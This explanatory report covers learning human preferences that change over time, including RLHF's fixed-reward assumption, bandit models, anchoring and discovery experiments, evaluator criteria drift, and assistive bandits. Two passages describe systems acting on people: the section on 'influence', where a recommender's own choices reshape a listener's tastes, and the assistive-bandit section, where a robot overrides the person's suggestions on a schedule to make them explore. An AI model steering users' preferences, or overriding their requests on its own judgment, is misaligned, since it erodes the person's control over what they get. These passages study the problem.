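# Human preferences that change while a system is learning them

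## Preference learning and the assumption that tastes stay fixed

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. A music service tracks which songs a listener skips. A chatbot company pays people to compare pairs of answers and trains the chatbot to give the kind they pick. When someone pushes a robot away from the edge of a table, the robot's software can treat the push as evidence about where that person wants the robot to go. A preference report is anything a person does that the learner (here always the machine) treats as evidence of what they want, such as a rating, choice, correction or comparison. The learner usually uses these reports to build a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it.

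Most work on preference learning assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. But people can't report a liking for food they have never eaten, they get tired of songs they once loved, their tastes change over the years, and a system that picks what they see can change what they like. These cases violate stationarity, the assumption that the process producing a person's preference reports stays the same over time. Stationarity also fails if a person's taste stays the same but they start grading more harshly.

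### From reports to a reward function

Ratings are the most familiar kind of report. Schnabel, Wan and Yang (2022), in *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice*, describe the usual set-up for recommenders. The training data record each user's response to each item. The learner fits a scoring function, which takes a user and an item and returns a number, so that the scores match the responses as closely as possible. The responses can be crude. In one classic version, every item the user has interacted with gets a 1 and everything else gets a 0.

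The basic version of preference learning ignores the date of a response, so a click from four years ago affects the score as much as a click from last night. Schnabel and colleagues observe that researchers often assume preferences stay fixed, and that practitioners cope by refreshing their models every few days or weeks. Refreshing adds new responses but does not by itself remove the old ones or reduce their weight. Some recommenders use the order of a user's recent actions, and these depend less on the assumption.

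Comparisons avoid one nuisance of ratings, which is that one person's 4 is another person's 3. They are the standard material for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Even where labellers give scores from 1 to 5, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often keep only which of the two answers scored higher. To get from "this one beat that one" back to numbers they use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a hidden score r and the better option wins more often, but not always:

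P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The odds depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a larger gap makes it more certain that the higher-scoring option will be chosen. The learner fits the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For language models, the scores come from a large network called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

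The formula assumes stationarity because r does not depend on time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a key assumption of the whole family of methods, including direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the assumption to the problems reinforcement learning was developed around, in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, the book notes, "constantly drift". A labeller's preferences may even shift within a single afternoon over a long run of examples, but the training procedure treats each label as independent of the ones before it.

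Someone who steers a robot arm through a task gives no scores and compares nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name for learning from such demonstrations, treats the demonstration as a choice all the same: out of every path the person could have taken, they took this one. Since people don't choose perfectly, the learner needs a rule for how often a person with a given reward function picks each option. The common rule is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model:

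P(c chosen) = exp(β·r(c)) / (sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every available option c′)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used the Boltzmann rule to treat a range of reports as choices. This requires the set of options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. A correction is a choice among all the nudges the person could have given. Switching the robot off is a choice between "stop here" and "carry on as planned". The learner can then apply Bayes's rule. It starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies that belief by the probability of the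 observed choice under that function, rescales so that the beliefs add up to one, and repeats with the next report.

Over a long series of reports, this procedure assumes that r and β stay fixed, since each new report updates belief about the same r. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) define a demonstrator as stationary if the person's policy, meaning the probability that they take each action in each situation, does not change over time. People who learn while they demonstrate are not stationary, and a later section discusses how to help them.

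So far the learner has only received reports. A recommender also has to decide what to show, and it gets responses only to what it showed. The simplest model of that predicament is the bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine: a repeated choice among options (arms) whose average payoffs the learner must find out by trying them. In the standard version, as Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, set it out, chance fixes the payoff distribution of every arm once, at the start of the game. Each round the learner pulls an arm and receives a random payoff from that arm's distribution. Regret is the payoff lost compared with a stated best way of choosing, which in this version means pulling the arm with the highest average every time:

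regret = sum over rounds of (average payoff of the best arm − average payoff of the arm chosen)

Pulling an arm 50 times adds 10 to the regret if its average reward is 0.2 below the best arm's. Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner can't know an arm is bad without trying it. Good algorithms try poor arms less and less often, so that total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. No algorithm can beat that rate on every problem. Trying poor arms less often makes sense only if they stay poor, and this setting assumes they do, because each arm's reward distribution is fixed at the start.

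Unlike the learner in the bandit, which observes the payoffs, most preference learning systems observe only what the person does. Chan and colleagues note that these systems infer preferences from behavior by assuming that people act almost optimally, with some noise, on preferences that don't change. If a person arranges their desk one way more often than another, the robot infers that they like it better that way.

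### What happens when the learner pools the reports

Suppose a person is choosing between two options, A and B. This month A is worth 1 more to them than B, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they choose A 73% of the time. Next month their taste has changed and B is worth 1 more than A, so they choose A 27% of the time.

If a learner pools an equal number of comparisons from each month, the person will have chosen A in exactly half of them. A gap of zero makes this record most probable, so the learner estimates that the person doesn't care, even though they had a clear favourite in both months.

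More data won't fix this. With 100 comparisons a month, the standard error on that estimate of zero is about 0.14. With 10,000 a month it is about 0.014, so the estimate appears far more precise but is still wrong. The estimate also depends on how many comparisons the system makes in each month, and an uneven split can make it favour the wrong option. Suppose the system asks 300 times in the first month and 100 times in the second. The person chooses A about 62% of the time overall, so the learner infers a gap of roughly 0.47 in favour of A, although the person now prefers B by a full point.

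A learner might also mistake a change in preference for indifference or random answering. If it has only A and B to go on, it can't tell these two apart, because β and the gap enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product. A 50% record fits a person with no preference as well as it fits a person with a strong preference who answers at random. Son and colleagues make the same point about training data for language models, where changes over time "appear as label noise". In either case, if the system now treats A and B as interchangeable and offers one at random, it offers the wrong one half the time, and the person loses half a point per choice on average in both months.

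The obvious fix is to make the reward function depend on time. Son and colleagues write the probability that a person chose A over B at time t as the same formula with r(A, t) and r(B, t) in place of r(A) and r(B). But if the reward function can change in any way from one moment to the next, a report from Monday is no evidence about Tuesday's preferences, so something has to limit how r may change. Son and colleagues cap the amount of change without specifying its form. Other limits are more specific, such as that enjoyment falls with repetition or that it changes only with experience. These limits are assumptions about why people change, and a learner with the wrong one will make errors specific to that assumption.

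Early economists mostly treated preferences as fixed, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites two ways of reading their position. One is that people's preferences really are stable, which is hard to believe. The other is that explanations with stable preferences are better because they are simpler than explanations in which tastes change. That is a reasonable choice of method for someone explaining last year's purchases. The simplification is harder to justify in a system that has to choose a person's next song, or act for them next week, because the person has to live with any mistakes it causes.

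### Five causes of changing reports

Suppose a streaming service plays jazz for a listener, who rates it once a month on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings are 4, 6, 7 and 5. A learner that assumes the listener's taste is fixed takes the average, 5.5, and treats the variation as noise, although at least five other explanations are possible.

The listener may have been finding out what they like. Someone who has hardly heard any jazz has an undiscovered preference, meaning a like or dislike they would have after trying it but cannot yet report. The 4 was close to a guess. After a few good records the listener guessed higher, perhaps too high, and after a duller one they came back down to 5. Giles and Chan use a listener new to a genre as an example of non-stationarity. Such a listener is a learning user, still estimating their own preferences from experience while the system learns from them.

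The listener may also have grown tired of jazz. Satiation is a temporary fall in enjoyment after repeated exposure, and enjoyment returns with rest. It explains the drop from 7 to 5 well, but not the rise before it. Discovery could explain the rise. In that case, the listener learned to like jazz over two months and then had too much of it.

A listener's taste may have drifted, which means it changed regardless of whether the system offered the item. For example, a listener might start to enjoy saxophone music after befriending a saxophonist in the spring, then lose interest after they fall out in the summer.

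The service may have changed the listener's taste. Influence is a change in preference caused by the system's own choices, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. Perhaps the service put jazz at the top of the home page for two months and then stopped, and the listener's liking for it rose and fell with the promotion. The comparison with doing nothing separates influence, where the system's choices create a new liking, from discovery, where the listener would have liked jazz all along had they tried it. The two can be hard to tell apart because the ratings could be identical.

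Finally, the listener may have changed how they use the scale while their enjoyment stayed the same. They might give pleasant music a 4 in the first month, raise it to a 6 or 7 after hearing some bad albums in other genres, then mark everything else down after hearing something magnificent. Giles and Chan describe a related case among paid labellers, who may not understand their instructions precisely at first and come to understand them by working through examples, so that their answers change even though what they value may not.

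The variation in the ratings could also be noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), writing about moral judgments in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue for separating real changes of mind from fluctuations in attention, fatigue and other arbitrary factors, because a system should follow only the real changes. A listener whose enjoyment stays at 5.5 but whose ratings vary by a point or so in either direction could easily produce 4, 6, 7, 5.

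Four ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the service still has to choose what to play next month. If the listener is satiated, it should give jazz a rest and then bring it back. If their taste has drifted, it has reason to trust the latest rating over the earlier ones. If they are still discovering the genre, it should play a wider variety of jazz. If they have only changed how they use the scale, it doesn't need to change anything. If they were influenced, it isn't clear that the service should take the 7 at face value. Researchers used comics in a field test, described later, to check whether real readers' ratings stay constant, as bandit models require.

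### Rested and restless change

Bandit researchers sort changing payoffs by what causes the change. In a rested bandit, an arm's payoff changes only when the learner chooses that arm (*Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits*, 2011). In a restless bandit, the arms change whatever the learner does, as in a casino whose owners may service or replace the slot machines (*Discrepancy-Based Algorithms for Non-Stationary Rested Bandits*, 2017). *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) credits rested bandits to Gittins and Jones in 1974 and restless ones to Whittle in 1988. In *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) write an arm's average payoff as μ(n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm in the rested case and the current time in the restless case.

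If change is rested, a learner can ignore an option for a year and still rely on its old estimate. But when change is restless, every estimate becomes outdated while the learner tries other options, so it has to keep rechecking the ones that did badly long ago.

| Cause | What changes | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The person's estimate of their own liking | Rested, if the person meets the item only through the system |
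| Satiation | Enjoyment, for a while | Between the two: exposure lowers it, time restores it |
| Drift | The taste itself | Restless |
| Influence | The taste itself | Rested, or spreading from the chosen option to others |
| Changed use of the scale | The number the person gives for the same enjoyment | Restless in form, if every item they rate shifts the scale |

Only drift clearly fits its category. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) describes satiation as "neither rested nor restless" because options the learner chooses change in one way and options it leaves alone change in another. Satiation depends on which arm the learner pulled and how long ago, and a separate line of bandit research deals with that case.

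Influencing one preference tends to affect others. Promoting jazz may raise a listener's liking for blues without changing their liking for metal. Genalti and colleagues built a model that can represent this by linking arms, so that pulling one also advances the payoff of every arm linked to it. If no two arms are linked, the bandit is rested. If all of them are linked, each pull advances every arm's payoff, so the number of pulls equals the time elapsed and the bandit is restless. Their example of an intermediate case is advertising, where promoting one product also increases sales of the products that go with it.

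The same device explains the odd entry for the rating scale. If every item a person rates shifts their standards slightly, every arm's reported payoff changes every round. In the learner's data, this is indistinguishable from restless change, even though the person still enjoys each item as much as before.

In the table, "chosen" means chosen by the system, but people also have experiences outside it. A listener who spends the weekend at a jazz festival comes back tired of jazz, and if the service played them no jazz, the change looks restless in its data. "Rested" and "restless" also describe only what triggers a change, not what changes in the person. Playing a song can trigger either discovery or influence, so this distinction can't separate the two.

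Once choices affect later payoffs, regret also needs a new benchmark, because comparing the learner with the single best arm no longer makes sense. Genalti and colleagues use policy regret, which compares the learner with the best whole course of action. A wrong choice then lowers the immediate payoff and also worsens the history that later payoffs depend on, so losses can continue even after the learner goes back to choosing well. This standard is much harder, and they prove that for an arbitrary pattern of links, finding the best course of action is NP-hard (no one knows an efficient general method), even for a learner that already knows every payoff curve. But the easier standard can badly mislead. A music service could have zero regret against the best single song and still infuriate its listener by playing that song every day, since the benchmark does the same.

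## How people find out what they like

Someone who has never heard jazz can still rate it for a music service. They might be guessing at a taste they already have, or making up a rating because the service asked for one. Economists and psychologists disagree about which usually happens, and the answer affects how much a learning system should trust a person's first report on anything new.

### Discovered and constructed preferences

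The economist Charles Plott thought that people discover preferences they already have. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), each person has coherent preferences, but biases can distort their choices when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, their choices come to reflect stable underlying preferences.

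Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish two kinds of learning from experience. Learning how the task works is "institutional learning", and learning one's own taste is "value learning". Someone at their first auction might bid badly because they don't understand the rules, even though they know how much they like the painting. A preference is undiscovered only if the person still has to learn their own taste.

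The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored value for a thing and build one when asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed how much an irrelevant number can affect that value. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy it. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

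Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and is asked whether they would pay $25. The range doesn't determine the answer, so the student says yes more or less arbitrarily. Having said yes, they will think a better bottle must be worth more than $25, and their later answers will be consistent with each other. Someone who saw only those later answers would think the student had known from the start how much the wine was worth to them.

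The researchers then used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price, to rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know what keyboards cost. After hearing 30 seconds of it, some people considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. In later trials, the 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average to hear more, compared with 40 cents in the 10-cent group. Everyone had already heard the noise, so inexperience can't explain the gap, and Ariely and colleagues report that further experience didn't shrink the effect.

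The opening question can even determine whether people see an experience as good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), the same three researchers describe a professor who read a class one minute of Walt Whitman and announced a 15-minute reading to follow. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit answered whether they would attend if paid that many dollars, while those with an even digit answered whether they would pay that many dollars to attend. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that their question had been assigned by chance. The students were then asked whether they would attend for free. Of those who had considered paying, 49% said yes, compared with only 9% of those who had considered being paid.

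Both views imply that a person's first rating of something they haven't tried is unreliable, but they differ on whether experience corrects it. Suppose two listeners would enjoy jazz equally, and a service asks one whether jazz deserves more than a 3 and the other whether it deserves more than an 8. Their first ratings may differ. If each has a fixed taste to discover, the gap should close as they listen. If they construct their preferences, the gap may last even though each listener's own ratings are consistent, so the service can't treat consistency as a sign of accuracy.

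In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) randomly assigned 200 students to 32 small markets and gave them a 30 ml sample of vinegar mixed with the sweet soft drink Lucozade. In each of six rounds, the students then bid the payment they wanted for drinking 60 ml more. The middle bid set the price, and anyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price. In the first round, the market a student was in explained 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance alone would produce. By the sixth round it explained 57%. Students' bids had moved towards the price in their own market, even though other people's dislike of vinegar is no evidence of your own. If each student had been discovering a fixed dislike, the average bids in different markets should have stayed similar.

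This is good evidence against Plott, but it doesn't fully support Ariely and colleagues either. Tufano also exposed his students to irrelevant starting prices, which had no significant effect. He suspects this is because he asked a list of yes-or-no questions about prices instead of asking for a number. He also mentions an experiment by Braga and others that found no significant pull towards the market price.

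Sugden also criticizes the hypothesis. He and his colleagues found that people often kept violating expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, after repeated practice with money at stake. He also recounts the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's objection that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if good choices needed no explanation. Kahneman compared this to studying illusions separately from the rest of vision. People overestimate distances in fog, and this mistake reveals that they use blur to judge distance. By the same reasoning, a social security number that shifts a price suggests that people routinely use whatever number is at hand to decide what something is worth.

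People probably discover some preferences and construct others. Ariely and colleagues chose a poetry reading because it is ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. People also seem better at ranking similar things than at valuing one of them. The students' prices for the keyboard varied widely, but nearly all of them ranked it above the trackball. This favours asking people to compare items, at least items of the same kind. Asking "this or nothing?" is riskier, since that was roughly the question about the free poetry reading.

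### How much people discover when trying things has a cost

Even if Plott is right, people may stop exploring before they have discovered everything they would like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied this by giving people fixed tastes and measuring how much of those tastes they discovered. Because the experiment assigned the tastes, it can show how well people would discover fixed tastes if they had them, but it can't test whether real people's tastes are fixed.

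In the experiment, 646 people played an online game in which they spent a small budget each round on bread and ten invented fruits. Everything cost 1 per unit. Bread was always available and gave 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value for that player, somewhere between 50 and 80 points, but at first the player saw only a guess. The software produced the guess by adding a random error to the true value, up to 25 points in either direction for some players and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit revealed the true value permanently. A player's score for a round was

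65 × (units of bread) + sum over fruits of (true value of the fruit × units bought)

and 1,000 points earned a dollar. The researchers also varied the budget (3 or 6 per round) and the length of the game (10 or 20 rounds). Half the fruits appeared in about a quarter of the rounds and half in about every second round. Real fruit would have filled people up, and everyone would have arrived with a different history of eating it.

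Players tried most of the goods and then stopped trying new ones. In the 20-round game, the share of goods tried levelled off at around 87%, even though players had been offered nearly all of them by the end. Half of these players never tried every good, and 86% tried nothing new in the last three rounds. In the 10-round game, only 16% of players tried every good.

Delaney and colleagues also counted choice reversals, where a player bought more of A than B in one round and more of B than A in a later one. After the first five rounds, when players had few earlier choices to contradict, reversals became less common as the game went on, as one would expect if players were learning what they liked. But a person who has stopped trying new things also makes stable choices, whether or not they know their own preferences, so a machine can't infer from stable choices that someone has finished discovering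 what they like.

Players were more likely to leave a fruit untried if it was rare, had a low starting guess, or appeared alongside attractive alternatives. Players with smaller budgets or shorter games tried fewer fruits. Larger errors in the guesses made players more willing to try a fruit with a low guess, presumably because they had less reason to believe the guess, and less willing to try one with a high guess. Players didn't always explore strategically. Those with 10 rounds tried more fruits in the first round than those with 20, even though the latter had more time to benefit from what they learned. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for this.

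By the last round of the long game, players earned 95.4% of the points they could have earned with full knowledge of their tastes. Undiscovered preferences explain only part of the missing 4.6%, because in 21% of choices across the experiment, players bought a fruit when they already knew that another one on offer was worth more. But the game made discovery easy, because the guesses were right on average and a single purchase revealed a fruit's exact value. Delaney and colleagues expect bigger losses with houses, jobs and partners, which people can't sample so easily.

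### Why low guesses last

Suppose someone guesses that an untried fruit is worth 4, knows that another is worth 5, and always takes whichever seems better. If the untried fruit is really worth 8, they lose 3 every time they choose and never find out. If they instead guess 8 for a fruit that is really worth 4, they try it, lose 1, learn its value, and go back to the familiar fruit. So they correct a wrong guess only when it is high enough to make them try the fruit.

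A more far-sighted person would allow for the chance that the guess is wrong. For example, they might think the untried fruit has a one-in-three chance of being worth 8 and a two-in-three chance of being worth 2. That averages 4, which is 1 less than the fruit they know. But a third of the time, trying it will gain them 3 on every later choice, an average gain of 1 per later choice. They should try it if they have two or more choices left after this one. With one left, they break even, and with none, they should stick to what they know. This is why longer games encouraged more trying, and why it can be reasonable never to try some things you would have loved.

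This asymmetry left the players in Delaney and colleagues' game too pessimistic. Their beliefs about the goods were right on average at the start, but about 2 points too low on average by the end of the 20 rounds. Their guesses for goods they had never tried were about 15 points too low. This could happen even to players who weren't pessimistic by temperament, because they tested their optimistic guesses and left their pessimistic ones untested.

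In the game, players knew a fruit's exact value after one purchase. In real life, a first experience can mislead. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the result as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Someone whose first experience is worse than usual avoids the thing and never finds out that they were unlucky, while someone whose first experience is better than usual goes back, and further experience corrects their overly high opinion.

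Suppose a restaurant serves meals worth 8 or 2 with equal chance, so the average is 5, and diners have a reliable alternative worth 4. Diners who judge the restaurant by the average of their own visits will stop going if their first meal is worth 2. Half of them will have that experience and go on believing the restaurant is worth 2. If all the others learned the true average of 5, the average opinion overall would be 3.5. It will be lower than that, because some of the others will have a run of bad meals and leave too.

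A recommender can make the problem worse by dropping jazz after one low rating, because then neither the listener nor the system will find out whether that rating was bad luck. A later section discusses robots that explore on a person's behalf.

### Evidence from commuting and eating

In February 2014, a two-day strike closed some London Underground stations and left others open, so many commuters had to find another way to work. This gave them a reason to test routes they had assumed were worse. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel card records to follow commuters and found that about one in twenty kept using a new route after the strike, although their old one was available again. These people had made the same journey many times and had good reason to look for the best route, but they hadn't found it. Because commuters can be wrong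 about travel times as well as their own tastes, the study is better evidence that people try too few options than it is for any claim about hidden preferences.

People might not need to try things if they could predict what they would like. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier work by Kahneman and Snell suggesting that people predict fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. Predicting how a taste will change seems much harder. In Kahneman and Snell's *Predicting a Changing Taste* (1992), people predicted how their liking for certain food and music would change, then had the same food and music daily for about a week. Their predictions had almost no correlation with the actual changes. Asking people how they will feel about something after a month is therefore a poor substitute for letting them try it for that long.

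One taste may not be enough for someone to find out whether they like a food. In *I Don't Like It; I Never Tried It*, Birch and Marlin (1982) gave two-year-olds unfamiliar foods to taste, some only a couple of times and others up to twenty. The children tended to prefer the foods they had tasted more often. A child's first refusal of a new cheese is therefore weak evidence of whether they will eat it next month. It is hard to tell whether these children discovered a liking or acquired one. A later section covers liking that grows with exposure.

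### Evaluators who find their standards by grading

People who judge language models' answers face the same difficulty with their standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a model's output automatically. The developer describes criteria and marks a sample of outputs good or bad. The tool then writes candidate tests for each criterion and keeps those that best match the developer's marks. This works smoothly only if the developer knows what they want before they start.

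Nine experienced developers tried the tool on a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked out their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift, though in this report's terms it is closer to discovery than to drift, since seeing the outputs causes the change. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but the tool didn't let them do so partway through grading. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another developer couldn't decide whether the model should be allowed to turn the hashtag #Nike into the company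 name Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Some developers went back and changed their earlier grades. One instead marked an output as bad twice, without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This looks a lot like the behavior of the wine buyers, whose later prices were consistent with an arbitrary first answer. A reward model trained on such grades would learn the developer's early mistake as if it were a firm preference, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the grades were consistent.

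Shankar and colleagues doubt that the developers' criteria would have settled with more time, because the developers were adjusting them to fit the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt would bring new outputs. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which errors their students make. But the sessions lasted only 45 to 75 minutes, and most of the developers had no chance to revise their criteria more than once, so the study shows that criteria change early on but not how long they keep changing.

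Later studies found similar changes among other people. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both experts in a field and ordinary users set criteria before seeing any outputs, then changed or added to them after seeing some. The experts' changes are more worrying because they had started from professional knowledge and may have been swayed by liking or disliking particular answers. Some users of EvalAssist, a tool described in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), made their criteria more specific, while others broadened them. A learning system therefore can't correct for the change by assuming that everyone's criteria shift in the same direction.

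*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* also raises the question of whether people are changing their criteria or merely reacting to the outputs they happen to see. Plott and Slovic disagree over the same question. The developers who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised they had never needed perfection, or may have lowered their standards to what the model could do. One could test this by showing two groups of evaluators different outputs and then having both grade the same new set. If the groups were discovering standards they already had, their grades should converge as they saw more examples. If the gap lasted, their standards would depend on which outputs they saw first.

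Tool builders have started to plan for criteria that emerge late. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for people who want a language model to give scores instead of a pass or fail. Its design starts from examples, on the view that people find their criteria by working with outputs, and adds a step for defining the scores. An evaluator can recognize a bad answer without knowing where the line between a 3 and a 4 should fall. To define that line, users have to compare outputs, work out what those with the same score share and how they differ from the rest, and then turn these observations into rules that cover every case, including difficult ones.

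## Helping a person who is still learning what they like

A music service could help someone who gave up on jazz after one dull record by playing them a better one. But it would first have to infer that they gave up too soon, and its only evidence is that they stopped asking for jazz. Most research on machines that help people avoids this difficulty by assuming that people know what they want. In an assistance game, a standard model in which a person and a robot work together towards the person's goal, the person knows the goal from the start and the robot has to learn it. Recent work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but the person always knows their current preferences, and the model fixes the sequence before play starts,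 so the robot can't affect it.

Chan and colleagues dropped the assumption in the assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on every arm the robot has pulled so far and the reward each pull gave.
2. The robot pulls an arm, which may be a different one. It remembers all the suggestions and all its own pulls, but it has never seen a reward.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and gets the reward.

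In their example, a robot helps someone organise a desk. Each bandit arm is a way of arranging the desk, and the reward is how much the person likes working there. The person asks for one arrangement after another to see what suits them. The robot can follow these requests, or it can try an arrangement that is better for the person's posture and that they would never have thought of.

If the robot could only watch, it would face the inverse bandit, the problem of working out the rewards from someone's choices. In the assistive bandit, it also decides what the person experiences next, so it can correct their mistakes. It never has to do worse than the person would alone, because it can always pull whichever arm they suggest. It also can't beat the best standard bandit algorithm, which observes the reward from every pull directly, while the robot gets at most the same information through the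 person's choices.

### Copying an informed person and copying a learner

Suppose the person already knows which arm is best but sometimes slips and suggests another. The robot can count the suggestions and pull the most common one. Each slip is independent of the others, so the best arm soon takes the lead and keeps it. Chan and colleagues' Proposition 1 puts a limit on the total regret, however long the game lasts:

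expected total regret ≤ sum over worse arms i of (average payoff of the best arm − average payoff of arm i) / (√f* − √f_i)²

Here f* is how often the person suggests the best arm, and f_i is how often they suggest arm i. Suppose two arms have average payoffs that differ by 0.3. If the person suggests the better one 90% of the time, the robot loses at most 0.75 in total, however many rounds it plays. A person acting alone who makes the same mistakes loses 0.03 a round and passes that total after 25 rounds. If the person is right only 60% of the time, the robot's limit rises to about 15. In a standard bandit, regret keeps growing, so helping someone who knows what they want is easier than learning from scratch.

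Proposition 3 extends the guarantee to anyone who suggests the best arm more often than any other. Copying that person's most frequent suggestion is consistent, meaning that the average regret per round falls to zero. A person who is still learning may not suggest the best arm most often.

Suppose the person knows from long experience that one arm gives a reward of 0.5. The other arm is new to them and gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. The person tries the new arm once and from then on greedily suggests whichever arm has the higher average so far. The robot pulls the arm suggested most often and breaks ties in favour of the current suggestion.

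In round 1 the person suggests the new arm and the robot pulls it. There is a 0.2 chance that the reward is 0. If it is, the person's average for the new arm is 0, so in round 2 they suggest the known arm. Each arm now has one suggestion, and the robot breaks the tie in favor of the current suggestion, so it pulls the known arm. The person learns nothing more about the new arm, so they suggest the known arm in every later round. They lose 0.3 a round on average, or about 300 over 1,000 rounds.

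This is the hot stove effect with a robot repeating the mistake. It happens in at least one game in five, so the expected loss stays at or above 0.06 a round however long people play. Proposition 4 proves that a greedy learner and a copying robot can fail this way, because once both choose the known arm in the same round, they choose it in every later round.

The robot follows the same rule in both cases, but the people make different kinds of mistakes. An informed person's mistake doesn't make another one more likely. The greedy person's mistake comes from remembering one bad result, and their own suggestions keep them from correcting that memory. Chan and colleagues call such errors "stateful and self-reinforcing". Collecting more data doesn't help, because even a thousand suggestions of the known arm would all be based on that one result.

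### Exploring on the person's behalf

The robot can fix this by making the person try each arm. Proposition 2 covers anyone who most often suggests the arm with the best average so far, even if they sometimes suggest a different one. The robot pulls each arm on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of what the person suggests. The rest of the time, it copies the person's most common suggestion. The scheduled pulls must never stop, so that the person's averages eventually become accurate, but they must become rarer, so that the average reward lost to them per round shrinks to zero.

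Suppose the robot pulls the new arm in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The person already knows what the other arm pays, so it needs no schedule. As before, round 1 pays 0. With probability 0.64, the new arm pays 1 in both rounds 2 and 4. The person's average for it is then two thirds, which is better than 0.5, so they suggest it from round 5. In round 6 the two arms have three suggestions each, the tie goes to the new arm, and the robot pulls it. Bad luck may later lead the person to suggest the known arm again, but the scheduled pulls continue, and in the long run the average for the new arm settles near 0.8.

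This safeguard sacrifices little reward. If the new arm had really averaged 0.2, each scheduled pull would have lost 0.3, for a total of 2.7 over the nine scheduled pulls in the first 1,000 rounds. The robot leads the person to try alternatives, roughly as the Underground strike did for London commuters, but it can choose how much reward to give up.

Still, consistency is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how long recovery takes. If bad luck keeps the new arm's average below 0.5 until round 512, the person will have suggested the known arm about 510 times by then. They then have to suggest the new arm about as many times before the robot follows, which takes until roughly round 1,000. The model also counts only payoffs, so it leaves out the annoyance of asking for one thing and getting another.

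### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

One might expect a person who learns well alone to do better with help, too. Chan and colleagues found that this isn't always so. Their best example is an old strategy for arms that pay either 1 or 0, "win-stay, lose-shift":

next suggestion = the arm the robot just pulled, if it paid 1; a random other arm, if it paid 0

A person using this strategy alone never settles on one arm. If one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.5, the person leaves the better arm after 20% of its pulls and the worse arm after 50%. In the long run, they spend two sevenths of their pulls on the worse arm and earn an average of about 0.086 less per round than they would by always pulling the better arm.

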